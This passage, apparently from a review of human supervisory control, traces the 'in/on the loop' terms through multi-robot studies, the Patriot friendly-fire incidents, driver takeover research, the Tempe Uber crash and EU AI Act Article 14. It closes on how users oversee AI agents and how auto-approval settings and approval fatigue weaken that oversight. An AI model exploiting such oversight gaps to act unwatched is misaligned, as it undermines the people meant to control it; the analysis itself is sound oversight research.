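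The formula also treats interaction effort as fixed, although it grows with the number of robots. In *Fan-out*, a 2004 study with simulated robots, Olsen and Wood divided an interaction into four parts. The user decides which robot needs attention, remembers or works out what that robot was doing, solves its problem and gives the command. A user with a single robot hardly has to do the first two.

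Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by putting a robot in a random place with a random goal and timing it until it got stuck. The times this gave were too high. Video recordings showed that users often redirected a robot when they saw it heading for a dead end, and gave it short, easy goals because they did not trust it with longer ones. How long a supervisor leaves a machine alone therefore depends on trust as well as on the machine, as Lee and Moray had found with their pasteurization plant.

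### When machines have to wait

The supervisor of five robots in the example has no spare time, so the schedule works only if each robot needs help just as the supervisor finishes with the previous one. If one interaction takes 40 seconds instead of 30, each of the other four robots stands idle for 10 seconds. Senders and his colleagues had worried about the same problem when they compared dials to customers queuing for a clerk.

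*Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) included waiting in its predictions of fan-out. Mary Cummings, a former US Navy pilot, led a laboratory on human supervision of automation at MIT. Corbin, Kunzi and Yue (2009) listed the study's three kinds of wait in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV's*, a presentation for an MIT course. A drone may wait while the operator finds and carries out a solution to its problem, while the operator deals with other drones, or because the operator has been slow to respond to a new situation.

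Suppose each robot in the example also waits 30 seconds for attention. If we add that to the interaction effort, fan-out falls from five to three:

$$\frac{120 + (30 + 30)}{30 + 30} = 3$$

This estimate is cautious, because while one robot waits in a queue, the supervisor is helping another. An experiment with missiles suggests that three is still a sensible number. Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain asked 42 US Navy personnel to supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight and redirect them to new targets. With 16 missiles, people performed worse and had poorer situation awareness. Cummings and Guerlain suggested that performance drops once an operator is busy more than about 70 percent of the time. Three robots would keep the supervisor in the example busy 60 percent of the time, and four would take 80 percent.

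In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation of independent drones, including the time drones spent waiting for the operator cut the predicted fan-out, the number of drones one person can control, by up to 67 percent. A cut of that size would reduce a prediction of six drones to two. Loss of situation awareness caused most of the waiting. Under management by exception, the automation acts unless the operator objects, so drones do not queue for approval. Predicted fan-out still fell by 36 percent, because a drone that needed help had to wait until the operator noticed.

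This arrangement, now called "on the loop", therefore lets one person supervise more machines than they could if they had to approve every action, but fewer than the simple formula predicts. It also made automation bias more likely. In a related experiment, Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, reported signs of it among operators who used management by exception.

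### Patriot's two modes

The US Army's Patriot system, which shoots down aircraft and missiles, shows what can happen when a supervisor has only seconds to object. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had studied Patriot since the late 1970s, described how it works in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode (level 5 on the 1978 scale), the system fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode (level 6), it fires unless an operator stops it. In either mode, the operator can abort a missile after launch.

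The logic for Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an older system designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another. When the Army first deployed Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode.

That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles. Intercepts happened too fast and were too complicated for people to control each step, so crews used the automatic mode. After the war, the Army was very confident in it, and then gave crews less training and assigned less experienced people to them. Hawley warned of the known problems with automation in an unpublished 1992 paper, but he could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training.

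### The friendly-fire incidents

American Patriot units engaged 11 targets during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles, and Patriot destroyed them all, as the Army stressed in *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004). The other two were friendly aircraft, which Patriot also destroyed, killing three airmen.

On 23 March, Patriot classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew believed they were under attack and fired in self-defence. They had less than ten seconds to decide, according to Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), a report on the Army's attempts to fit the system to its operators.

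Commanders then wanted a second look before Patriot fired, so they had units put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. He did not know or had forgotten that his units were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired, and the missile searched for a target with its own seeker and found a US Navy F/A-18.

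| Setting | What Patriot did | What it took to fire |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | Waited for authorisation | An operator's approval |
| Automatic | Fired by itself | No objection from the operator |
| Automatic, launchers on standby | Held fire until a launcher was ready | An order that also meant "prepare" |

The standby rule was meant to put a person back in the loop. It failed because an order the officer gave only to get the system ready could make it fire. A person who does not know they are giving approval isn't exercising control, even though the system can't act without them.

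An Army board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not stopped the missile after launch. Hawley thought this unfair and an example of hindsight bias. The crews had done what the Army trained them to do, and he doubted that the launch crew knew they had engaged an F/A-18.

### How operators became supervisors

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep operators vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In the 2007 report, Hawley traced the problem to decisions made years before the war. A series of upgrades had turned Patriot's operators into supervisors, but the Army had not changed its training, procedures or staffing to match.

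Tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft. Its developers did not fully fix this, and the crews' training did not cover it. Crews learned to react quickly and trust the system without question. The Army's human-factors specialists kept checking Patriot's controls and displays and giving operators questionnaires, as though people still operated it manually. When tests revealed problems with human performance, people tended to dismiss them as training issues to fix later, and most were never fixed.

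The board of inquiry had also criticised the training for emphasising rote drills. Hawley and colleagues explained in 2005 that trainees learned facts about air defence in the classroom and how to work the controls in a simulator, but had little practice in deciding what to do in a particular situation. Such training works for tasks that are the same every time, like setting up the equipment, but does not prepare trainees to question an unusual radar track in ten seconds.

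Friendly aircraft accounted for two of Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18 percent, but the share of all observed aircraft that it misclassified could have been much lower. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, which gave Patriot units millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft. Even if only one observation in a million led to an engagement, a few friendly-fire incidents would still be likely. Operators who had repeatedly seen the system classify aircraft correctly would also have had little reason to doubt it.

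According to SpaceNews, the board concluded that Patriot had too much autonomy in Iraq and that troops should have had a greater role in choosing targets. It recommended moving towards a "man-in-the-loop" philosophy and training crews on confusing scenarios with surprises. Hawley also wanted people to make firing decisions, but he put more weight on the crews' expertise. He later wrote that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated, whatever authority the crew has.

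Requiring more human approval also had a drawback. After the second incident, the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile may arrive before permission is given, so the rule largely stopped Patriot from being useful. Patriot did not fire again in that campaign, and fortunately no more missiles came.

Hawley's explanation rests on two incidents, interviews and documents, some of them classified. He had also predicted the trouble, which might have made him quicker to see his warnings confirmed. However, events after the war support him. When the Army tested new software and a new command post in 2006, the crews' training again fell short and friendly-fire incidents still occurred in the test. The Army changed some of its training and taught crews to question the system's classifications, but in 2017 Hawley wrote that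 courses were still too short and that soldiers did not stay in the job long enough to become proficient.

### From touch-feedback devices to drones

In 2017 Hawley defined "on-the-loop control" as another term for supervisory control, but early uses of the phrase suggest that it did not come from research on that subject.

The earliest printed use of "human on the loop" that Anderson and Fort found is in a 2000 paper by McLaughlin and others about haptic devices that let visitors to a virtual museum explore the exhibits by touch. The paper dealt with keeping the control loop stable despite the unpredictable person in it, which had also concerned engineers in the 1950s. Anderson and Fort think that "on" may have come from the idea of "hands-on" contact with an object's surface. The person was not monitoring anything, and the closest thing to a supervisor in that system was the algorithm that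 compensated for the person's behaviour.

The modern meaning appears in the US Air Force's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009–2047*, which set out how drones might develop. It predicted that people would increasingly be "on the loop" instead of "in the loop", monitoring the execution of certain decisions. The earliest use in the sense of monitoring that Anderson and Fort list came two years later, in a 2011 paper by Stouch and others on planning drone missions.

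The Air Force plan also referred explicitly to the OODA loop, a model of combat decisions developed by the American fighter pilot John Boyd, and not to a control loop like the ones Sheridan drew. OODA stands for observe, orient, decide and act, and Boyd argued that the side that completes this cycle faster gains the advantage. The planners expected computers to complete it in a tiny fraction of a second, which would leave people too slow to take part in every cycle.

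In November 2012, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. It divided robotic weapons into three types: "in the loop" and "on the loop", both in their current senses, and "out of the loop", for weapons that attack without any human input. The report brought these phrases into a public debate about law and ethics.

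The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons two days later, and used its own terms. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention, even if a person can stop it. The 2012 version called such a weapon "human-supervised" if operators could intervene and end an attack before it did unacceptable damage. The 2023 revision changed the term to "operator-supervised".

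An on-the-loop weapon is therefore a kind of autonomous weapon under the directive, but the three types in *Losing Humanity* could make it seem to fall between autonomy and human control.

*What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, a training card produced with the British defence laboratory Dstl, says that the phrase "in the loop" does not appear in formal British or American doctrine. It mentions one exception in American defence policy, the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which commits the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for decisions on using nuclear weapons. The card omits the 2009 Air Force plan, but it is right that the phrases spread mostly without official definitions.

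### Did supervisory control research produce the phrase?

Level 6 of the 1978 scale described this arrangement before the phrase existed, but that does not show where the phrase came from. Hawley's writing is better evidence, because he wrote about the same weapon, Patriot, before and after the phrase became common. His 2005 report with two colleagues explained Patriot through Sheridan's work, including the nested loops and the five functions. It called operators supervisory controllers and discussed what happens when they leave the control loop, but did not call them "on the loop". By 2017 he was using the two terms interchangeably. He seems to have adopted the phrase as a new name for something he already knew from the research.

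Researchers studying supervisory control of drones also adopted the phrase "on the loop". In 2012, three years after the Air Force plan, Cummings and others used "human-on-the-loop" to describe an experiment in which people guided automated planners.

Earlier researchers had also pictured the supervisor as outside the control loop or inside a slower one, and neither view leads naturally to the word "on". Most likely, military planners popularised "on the loop" by contrasting it with "in the loop", which engineers had been using since the 1950s, and researchers then recognised that the new phrase described what they already studied. We don't know who first used it in this sense, and engineers may have used it in conversation before 2009.

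### One phrase, several powers

People who use "on the loop" disagree about what the person can do. In *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, an essay for a NATO-accredited centre on air power, Cowen and Williams (2021) say that a person on the loop controls only planning. In their account, only a person in the loop has complete control over starting and stopping the automation.

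| Source | What a person on the loop does |
|---|---|
| US Air Force plan, 2009 | Monitors the execution of certain decisions |
| Cummings and others, 2012 | Actively guides an automated planner |
| *Losing Humanity*, 2012 | Oversees a weapon and can override it |
| Hawley, 2017 | Sets goals, monitors and intervenes |
| Cowen and Williams, 2021 | Controls only the planning |

The British training card points to another ambiguity: people seldom state which loop they mean. It gives the example of the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. A pilot identifies a hostile aircraft and launches the missile, which then flies to the right area, finds the target with its own radar and steers towards it. The pilot is in the loop for the launch decision but out of the loop for the guidance. The card also lists people who are over, beside and after the loop, but these terms are ambiguous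 too unless the loop is specified. Anderson and Fort similarly objected that people keep inventing terms for new contexts without settling what the old ones mean.

### Does it overstate what a monitor can do?

Other critics accept the usual definition but doubt that a person can do what it implies. In the Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* (2021), Kobi Leins and Anja Kaspersen argued that policymakers had taken an engineering term for a person who could halt a system and changed it to move people further away. The Air Force plan did describe such a move, but the naval research of the 1950s shows that the first "human in the loop" was a component that corrected errors, not someone with the power to halt the machine.

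Several of their objections match the findings on supervisory control. People get bored when a machine mostly runs itself, machines may act too fast for anyone to challenge them, delays make remote supervision harder, and people lose skills they no longer use. They contrasted today's systems with the case of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who correctly judged in 1983 that a warning of an American nuclear attack was false. They wrote that he had 30 minutes, while automated systems now decide in milliseconds.

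They also argued that no single person can understand and oversee all the sensors, data and code in a complex system, let alone intervene meaningfully. This goes further than the research does. A supervisor doesn't have to understand every component to stop a machine that is obviously doing the wrong thing. The objection is stronger when the fault is hard to see, as with the false track in 2003, because the supervisor then has to know how the system could have been misled.

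*Losing Humanity* recognised this weakness in its categories. It counted a weapon as fully autonomous if a person was officially on the loop but supervised it so little that they were effectively out of the loop. Hawley had seen the same thing in air defence, where officials would claim "positive human control" over a system even if that meant little more than "a warm body" at the controls. He said it was in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

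But if many ballistic missiles arrive at once, operators who approve each engagement, or who supervise the automation too closely, may be overwhelmed. So he wanted crews with enough experience to know when to trust the system and when to look more closely, rather than crews who approve every shot. Cowen and Williams likewise preferred systems that need a person's consent, because this keeps the person engaged, but they made an exception for when there is almost no time to respond.

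The critics' evidence comes mainly from cases where a person had seconds to veto a machine's decision. Supervisors can add more when they have time and something useful to contribute. In the 2012 experiment by Cummings and others, people supervised a simulated team of unmanned vehicles that searched for and tracked targets. The vehicles' automated planners could work without human help, but people who guided the planners improved the team's performance by up to 50 percent.

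## From 2012: taking back control of an automated car

The driver of a partly automated car may have only seconds to intervene, as Patriot crews did, but without the training the Army gave those crews. In 2012 Oliver Carsten and colleagues reported that people took up more activities unrelated to driving when the car did more of the driving. Researchers then wanted to know how quickly a driver occupied with something else could resume control.

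Drivers are much easier to recruit than pilots or nuclear plant operators, so researchers soon had more data on intervention by drivers than by any other operators. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants, and 116 of those studies dated from 2015 or later.

### The driver's duty at levels 2 and 3

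At level 2 on SAE's scale of driving automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to intervene at once, because the car may give no warning. At level 3, the car monitors the road, so the driver may read or watch a film, but must take over when the car issues a takeover request, for example because the lane markings have disappeared.

The level 2 driver therefore has the monitoring job that Fitts and his colleagues doubted people could do. The level 3 driver doesn't have to monitor, and so is more exposed to the out-of-the-loop performance problem.

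### In, on and out of the loop at the wheel

Researchers on driving used "out of the loop" in different ways. Some meant that the driver had taken their hands and feet off the controls, and others that the driver had stopped paying attention. A working group from Europe, North America and Japan, which included several carmakers, tried to settle what the term meant. In *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving*, Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018) reported that even the group's specialists disagreed fundamentally about what "the loop" was. The paper's definitions depend on who physically controls the car and whether the driver is monitoring the situation.

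| | Driver is monitoring | Driver is not monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver physically controls the car** | In the loop | Out of the loop |
| **Automation physically controls the car** | On the loop | Out of the loop |

They used "monitoring" to mean understanding the situation and how it will develop, so looking at the road isn't enough. Monitoring doesn't have to take conscious effort, since an experienced driver on a familiar road does much of it automatically. They also treated the three states as points on a continuum. For instance, a driver who feels the automation's steering through the wheel is still partly in the loop.

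In military use, these phrases describe a person's authority to act, so the same operator can be classified differently under the driving definitions. A driver reading messages in a level 2 car can still brake at any moment, and so is on the loop in the military sense but out of the loop in the driving sense. A Patriot operator who must authorise each launch is in the loop in the military sense, but would be on the loop at most by the driving definitions, because the computer guides the weapon.

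In driving research, being "in the loop" requires physical control, as it did in the 1950s. It also requires attention, so someone driving a car with no automation can be out of the loop if their mind isn't on the driving.

### The steps of a takeover

Suppose a level 3 car is travelling at 110 km/h when its sensors detect two crashed vehicles blocking the lane. The driver is reading on a phone. The car sounds a takeover request 7 seconds before it would reach the wreck, which is about 214 metres away. The driver has to:

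1. Notice the sound and recognise what it means.
2. Look up from the phone at the road.
3. Understand the scene, including whether the next lane is free.
4. Choose whether to brake or change lanes.
5. Put the phone down, move hands and feet to the controls, and act.

Some of these steps can overlap, since a driver can reach for the wheel while still looking around. Researchers can time when the driver's eyes leave the phone, when they reach the road and when the hands touch the wheel. The most common measure is takeover time, which runs from the request, or from the critical event if there is no request, to the driver's first intervention. In many studies, an intervention means turning the steering wheel by 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal 10 percent of the way down.

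### How long drivers take

Zhang and colleagues collected 520 average takeover times, one for each group or condition, from the 129 studies. The mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. At 110 km/h, a car travels 83 metres in 2.72 seconds.

The average time drivers took to take back control ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had no reason to hurry. Drivers generally took longer when they were given more time, and they used the extra time to check their mirrors or adjust their position in the seat.

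Zhang and colleagues also built a statistical model to separate the effects of different factors on takeover time. It predicts the logarithm of the time, so each factor multiplies the time instead of adding a fixed number of seconds. The baseline is an urgent level 3 takeover with an audible request, where the driver is doing something visual, such as watching a film, but isn't holding a device, and no other traffic affects the response.

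| Situation | Predicted average | Distance at 110 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2.15 s | 66 m |
| Driver is holding a device | 2.71 s | 83 m |
| Request is not audible | 2.66 s | 81 m |
| Driver must allow for other traffic | 2.58 s | 79 m |
| Urgency is low | 3.43 s | 105 m |

Holding a device multiplies the time by about 1.26. If urgency is also low, the prediction is 3.43 × 1.26, or about 4.3 seconds.

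In experiments that compared conditions directly, using a handheld device added an average of 1.33 seconds to the time drivers took to regain control, which is more than the model predicts for an urgent takeover. Each of these comparisons used at most 17 studies, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The effect also has a plausible physical cause. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues found that moving the arms back to the controls took longer than noticing and processing the request.

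Drivers also responded about a second faster the second time they had to take over. Because 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people in more than one condition, many probably underestimate how long a surprised driver would take. Age had no consistent effect, perhaps because older drivers took over promptly even when they didn't have to.

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, also found that takeover requests shorten response times. But it found that drivers responded faster in heavier traffic, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that they took longer when they had to allow for other road users. Traffic can make a takeover more urgent but also give the driver more to check, so its effect may depend on the scenario.

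### Fast responses and good ones

A driver who jerks the wheel after one second has a short takeover time, but may steer into another car. Some studies found that drivers who had little time to take over responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. Researchers judge the quality of a takeover by what happens after the first response, such as how hard the car brakes or swerves and how close it comes to a collision.

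In an earlier review, Jonas Radlmayr and Klaus Bengler concluded that drivers given longer warnings took over more slowly but better, and that less than 7 seconds was too little for a fully distracted driver. Another review suggested that 10 seconds was enough. Zhang and colleagues declined to recommend a safe warning time because they had only average times, and crashes depend on the slowest drivers. If nine drivers take 2 seconds and one takes 9, the average is 2.7 seconds, but the slowest driver hits an obstacle 7 seconds away.

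Their results suggest that slow takeovers are a bigger problem in conditions where the average takeover time is long, because times also varied more between drivers in those conditions. The averages also leave out people who never responded. Nearly all the studies used simulators, where nobody can get hurt, so drivers may feel less need to hurry than on a road. For these reasons, Zhang and colleagues thought designers should give drivers more time, for example with longer-range sensors, instead of aiming for the shortest possible takeover.

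### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own experimental driving system. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the collision from the car's data and a camera facing the operator.

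| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Had not detected the pedestrian | Looked down |
| 5.6 | Detected her by radar and classified her as a vehicle | Was looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" | Was looking down |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, but not in the car's path | Was looking down |
| 1.5 | Classified her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her | Was looking down |
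| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, and began a one-second delay before any braking | Looked up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually | Was looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengaged | Began to steer |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph (63 km/h). The operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The system had detected the woman in plenty of time but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was walking across the road. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

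Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second, Uber relied on the operator to notice the danger, but the car did not alert her when the delay began. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking, partly because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. In a Volvo simulation, those systems avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

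The operator was on the loop throughout in the military sense, because the car drove itself and she could override it at any time. She was out of the loop, as Merat and colleagues define it, whenever she stopped monitoring the road. She spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes.

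The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before the impact, and an operator who first saw the pedestrian then would have had to brake as hard as possible within 1.9 seconds to stop in time. That is less than the average takeover time in the 129 studies, although many participants in those studies were distracted. Braking later would still have made the impact less severe.

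### What Uber did about attention

The operator had much more preparation than an ordinary motorist. She had completed three weeks of training and had covered the same route 73 times with the automation on. Uber banned phones and required operators to keep their hands just above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake.

But Uber rarely checked whether they did so. The camera facing the operator recorded video, but supervisors usually watched it only after someone had reported a possible violation. In the 11 months to February 2018, these checks caught 18 operators using phones. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash.

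About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the crew from two people to one so that it could put more cars on the road. The second person had recorded events on a laptop and could have noticed a hazard or a colleague looking at a phone. The remaining operator took over the recording on a tablet, and she sometimes had to look away from the road to use it.

The NTSB identified the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automation because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to address their complacency as contributing factors. The other factors were Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. When Uber resumed testing that December, it put two people in each car and installed a camera system that alerted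 the operator and sent a report to a supervisor when the operator looked away for several seconds.

### Cameras and attention reminders

Cars sold to the public check the driver's attention in two main ways. A sensor in the steering wheel can detect the force of the driver's hands, and a camera can follow the driver's face or eyes. If the driver seems inattentive, the car gives a reminder, and some cars eventually slow down and lock the driver out of the automation.

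Drivers can easily satisfy steering-wheel sensors without watching the road. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation that American insurers fund, ran two month-long studies of partial automation. In the first, drivers were much more likely to check their phones or eat when using the automation than when driving unassisted, according to Fleet Management Weekly's *Drivers Quickly Learn to Skirt Limits Set by Partial Automation Systems*.

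IIHS described a second study under the same title. It followed 14 people who had never used partial automation as they drove a 2020 Tesla. At the time, Tesla's Autopilot monitored drivers only through a sensor in the steering wheel. David Harkey, IIHS's president, said that if drivers learn that paying attention means nudging the wheel every few seconds, they will do just that.

A camera is a better check on attention because it can detect where the driver is looking. But in March 2024, IIHS reported in *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* that none of 14 systems met all its requirements for driver monitoring. Ford's came close, but did not detect when the driver's hands were busy with something else. BMW's did not react when testers covered the camera, and Mercedes-Benz's had no driver-monitoring camera.

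Even a perfect camera cannot detect whether a driver understands what they are looking at, and Merat and colleagues' definition of monitoring requires that understanding. Its warning may also come too late. If a camera in Tempe had sounded an alert after the operator had looked down for 3 seconds, she would have had about one second to look up, see the pedestrian and brake in time to stop. Alerts earlier in the trip might have helped more by discouraging her from watching the phone at all.

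Reminders also have to be acceptable to the people who need them. *Subaru drivers' experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system*, a survey of owners, points out that drivers who receive many alerts are probably the ones who would benefit most, so it recommends ways to make the alerts more acceptable.

Some cars also keep drivers physically involved by letting them make small steering adjustments without switching the automation off, a form of shared control. Owners of these cars were 40 to 48 percent less likely than others to say they would keep their hands off the wheel, according to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*. The survey measured only what people said they would do, and a driver with hands on the wheel may still not be watching the road.

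The institute was still concerned about distraction in 2026. Harkey said in WTOP News' *New driver-assist, self-driving tech promising, but complete safety data still years out* (2026) that partial automation could improve safety but might also encourage risky behaviour. Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work* reports that some driver-assistance systems may increase distraction.

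Looking away for two seconds doubles the risk of a crash or near-crash, according to IIHS's *Study shows police reports undercount cellphone use before crashes* (2026), which makes the case for reminders strong in principle. But the ratings tested what the systems could detect, and the surveys asked about drivers' opinions and intentions, so neither shows how many crashes monitoring prevents.

Police reports would be a poor way to find out whether drivers were using their phones before a crash. In the 2026 study, data from safe-driving apps showed that drivers had used their phones in the 30 seconds before 7 percent of single-vehicle crashes and 8 percent of two-vehicle crashes. Police had recorded phone use in less than 1 percent of the same crashes.

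## From 2019: human oversight in AI law and of AI agents

Driving researchers needed definitions only for vehicles, but people drafting rules for artificial intelligence needed terms that also covered software that nobody steers, such as programs that sort job applications or analyze X-rays. In Europe, the drafters began with the "loop" phrases.

### The 2019 definitions

In April 2019, an expert group appointed by the European Commission published guidelines on AI ethics. The Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* page lists seven requirements, starting with human agency and oversight. Developers can provide that oversight by having a human in the loop, on the loop or in command.

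| Term | What the person can do, by the 2019 definition |
|---|---|
| In the loop | Intervene in every decision cycle of the system |
| On the loop | Intervene while others are designing the system, and monitor it in operation |
| In command | Oversee the system's overall activity, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and decide when and how to use it |

The first definition is less strict than the military one, under which a system waits for a person's approval. Suppose a bank's software decides on loans, and an employee can change any decision before the customer hears of it. The software needs nobody's approval, but the bank has a human in the loop by the 2019 definition, even if the employee hardly ever looks at the decisions. The group thought that even this much intervention was in many cases neither possible nor desirable.

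The meaning of "on the loop" widened to include a role in design. An engineer who helps set the loan criteria and then watches the results would be on the loop, even if they couldn't stop a particular decision. For a Patriot operator, being on the loop meant having the power to stop the system.

Anderson and Fort found a few online uses of "human in command" from 2017, all connected with the preparation of the guidelines. They also noted that the group had dropped older meanings of "human in the loop". In control engineering, the term had meant a person who serves as a component, and in machine learning, since the early 1990s, a person who trains an algorithm. The 2019 definitions put the person outside the system, directing it. Anderson and Fort thought this avoided the question of whether it is ethical to treat a person as part of a machine.

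Later writers mostly used "in the loop" and "on the loop" in their usual senses. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), which examines how such arrangements fail and who is responsible when they do, describes people on the loop as supervisors who intervene only when necessary. The Spanish government's data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), illustrates "on the loop" with an analyst who can reverse a banking system's automatic blocks on suspicious transactions, and "in the loop" with a doctor who confirms a diagnosis after software has flagged a possible tumour.

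The portal gives a building's automated climate control as an example of "out of the loop". But the person who sets the temperature and can change it is a supervisor in Sheridan's sense. The portal's human in command also sets limits and leaves the rest to the system, so the same building manager could count as both "out of the loop" and "in command".

### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts extensive duties on "high-risk" systems, including some of those used in hiring, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Its article on human oversight contains none of the "loop" phrases. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider, usually the company that develops the system, must enable the people who oversee it to:

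- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much (the article uses the term "automation bias");
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a "stop" button or something similar.

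The article qualifies the whole list with "as appropriate and proportionate". The provider can build the necessary measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to take.

Someone on the loop could do everything on this list. Article 14 requires approval before an action only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

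Separate confirmation is sensible because two people who check separately are less likely to talk each other into the same mistake, though both may still defer to the software. In Skitka and Mosier's experiment, the crews of two worked together and did hardly better than people working alone.

Awareness of automation bias is a weaker safeguard, since warnings about it did little in the experiments. Experiencing the computer's failures helped more, but Article 14 doesn't require overseers to have had that experience.

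The article requires that people be able to oversee a system "effectively" but doesn't define how to measure this. *TechDispatch 2/2025* (2025), from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), separates two standards. Oversight is "meaningful" if a person actively takes part and improves decisions, rather than being there as a formality, and "effective" if it has a tangible benefit, such as preventing harm.

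Gaube and colleagues also judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They describe three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this. The overseer can take over when the system fails or reaches its limits, find and correct its errors, or intervene so selectively that the person and the system together do better than either alone. A provider could supply everything on the Article 14 list and still fall short of these standards, because the system's overseers might catch few errors.

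As of October 2026, the article's requirements do not yet apply. The duties for many high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to a law firm's summary, Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), stand-alone systems in the listed fields now have until 2 December 2027, and AI in products that EU safety law already covers has until 2 August 2028.

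According to another firm's summary, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. Article 14 is in the second section. The Commission's updated text, which marks the Omnibus's changes, shows none to the article's wording.

### How a user supervises an AI agent

A chatbot answers a request with text, while an AI agent can also act on it. The agent's language model reads the request and produces an instruction, such as a command to open a file. Ordinary software carries out the instruction and adds the result to the model's input, and the model produces the next instruction. The cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit. A coding agent might edit a program, run tests, read the error message and edit the program again.

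This resembles Sheridan's two nested loops. The agent acts, reads the result and corrects itself in the inner loop, while the user sets the goal, watches and sometimes intervenes in the outer one.

Many agents pause before certain actions and ask for permission. The user can also read the commands and the model's written reasoning as they appear, and interrupt. Coding agents commonly have a setting that approves some or all actions automatically. A user who switches it on goes from being in the loop to being on it, and is out of the loop in Merat and colleagues' sense once they stop paying attention. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed people about everyday AI use, one of whom would scroll through YouTube while the agent worked.

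### Approval fatigue

Users who face one permission request after another stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue". This happens partly because users get tired, and partly because clicking "yes" is easier than the alternatives.

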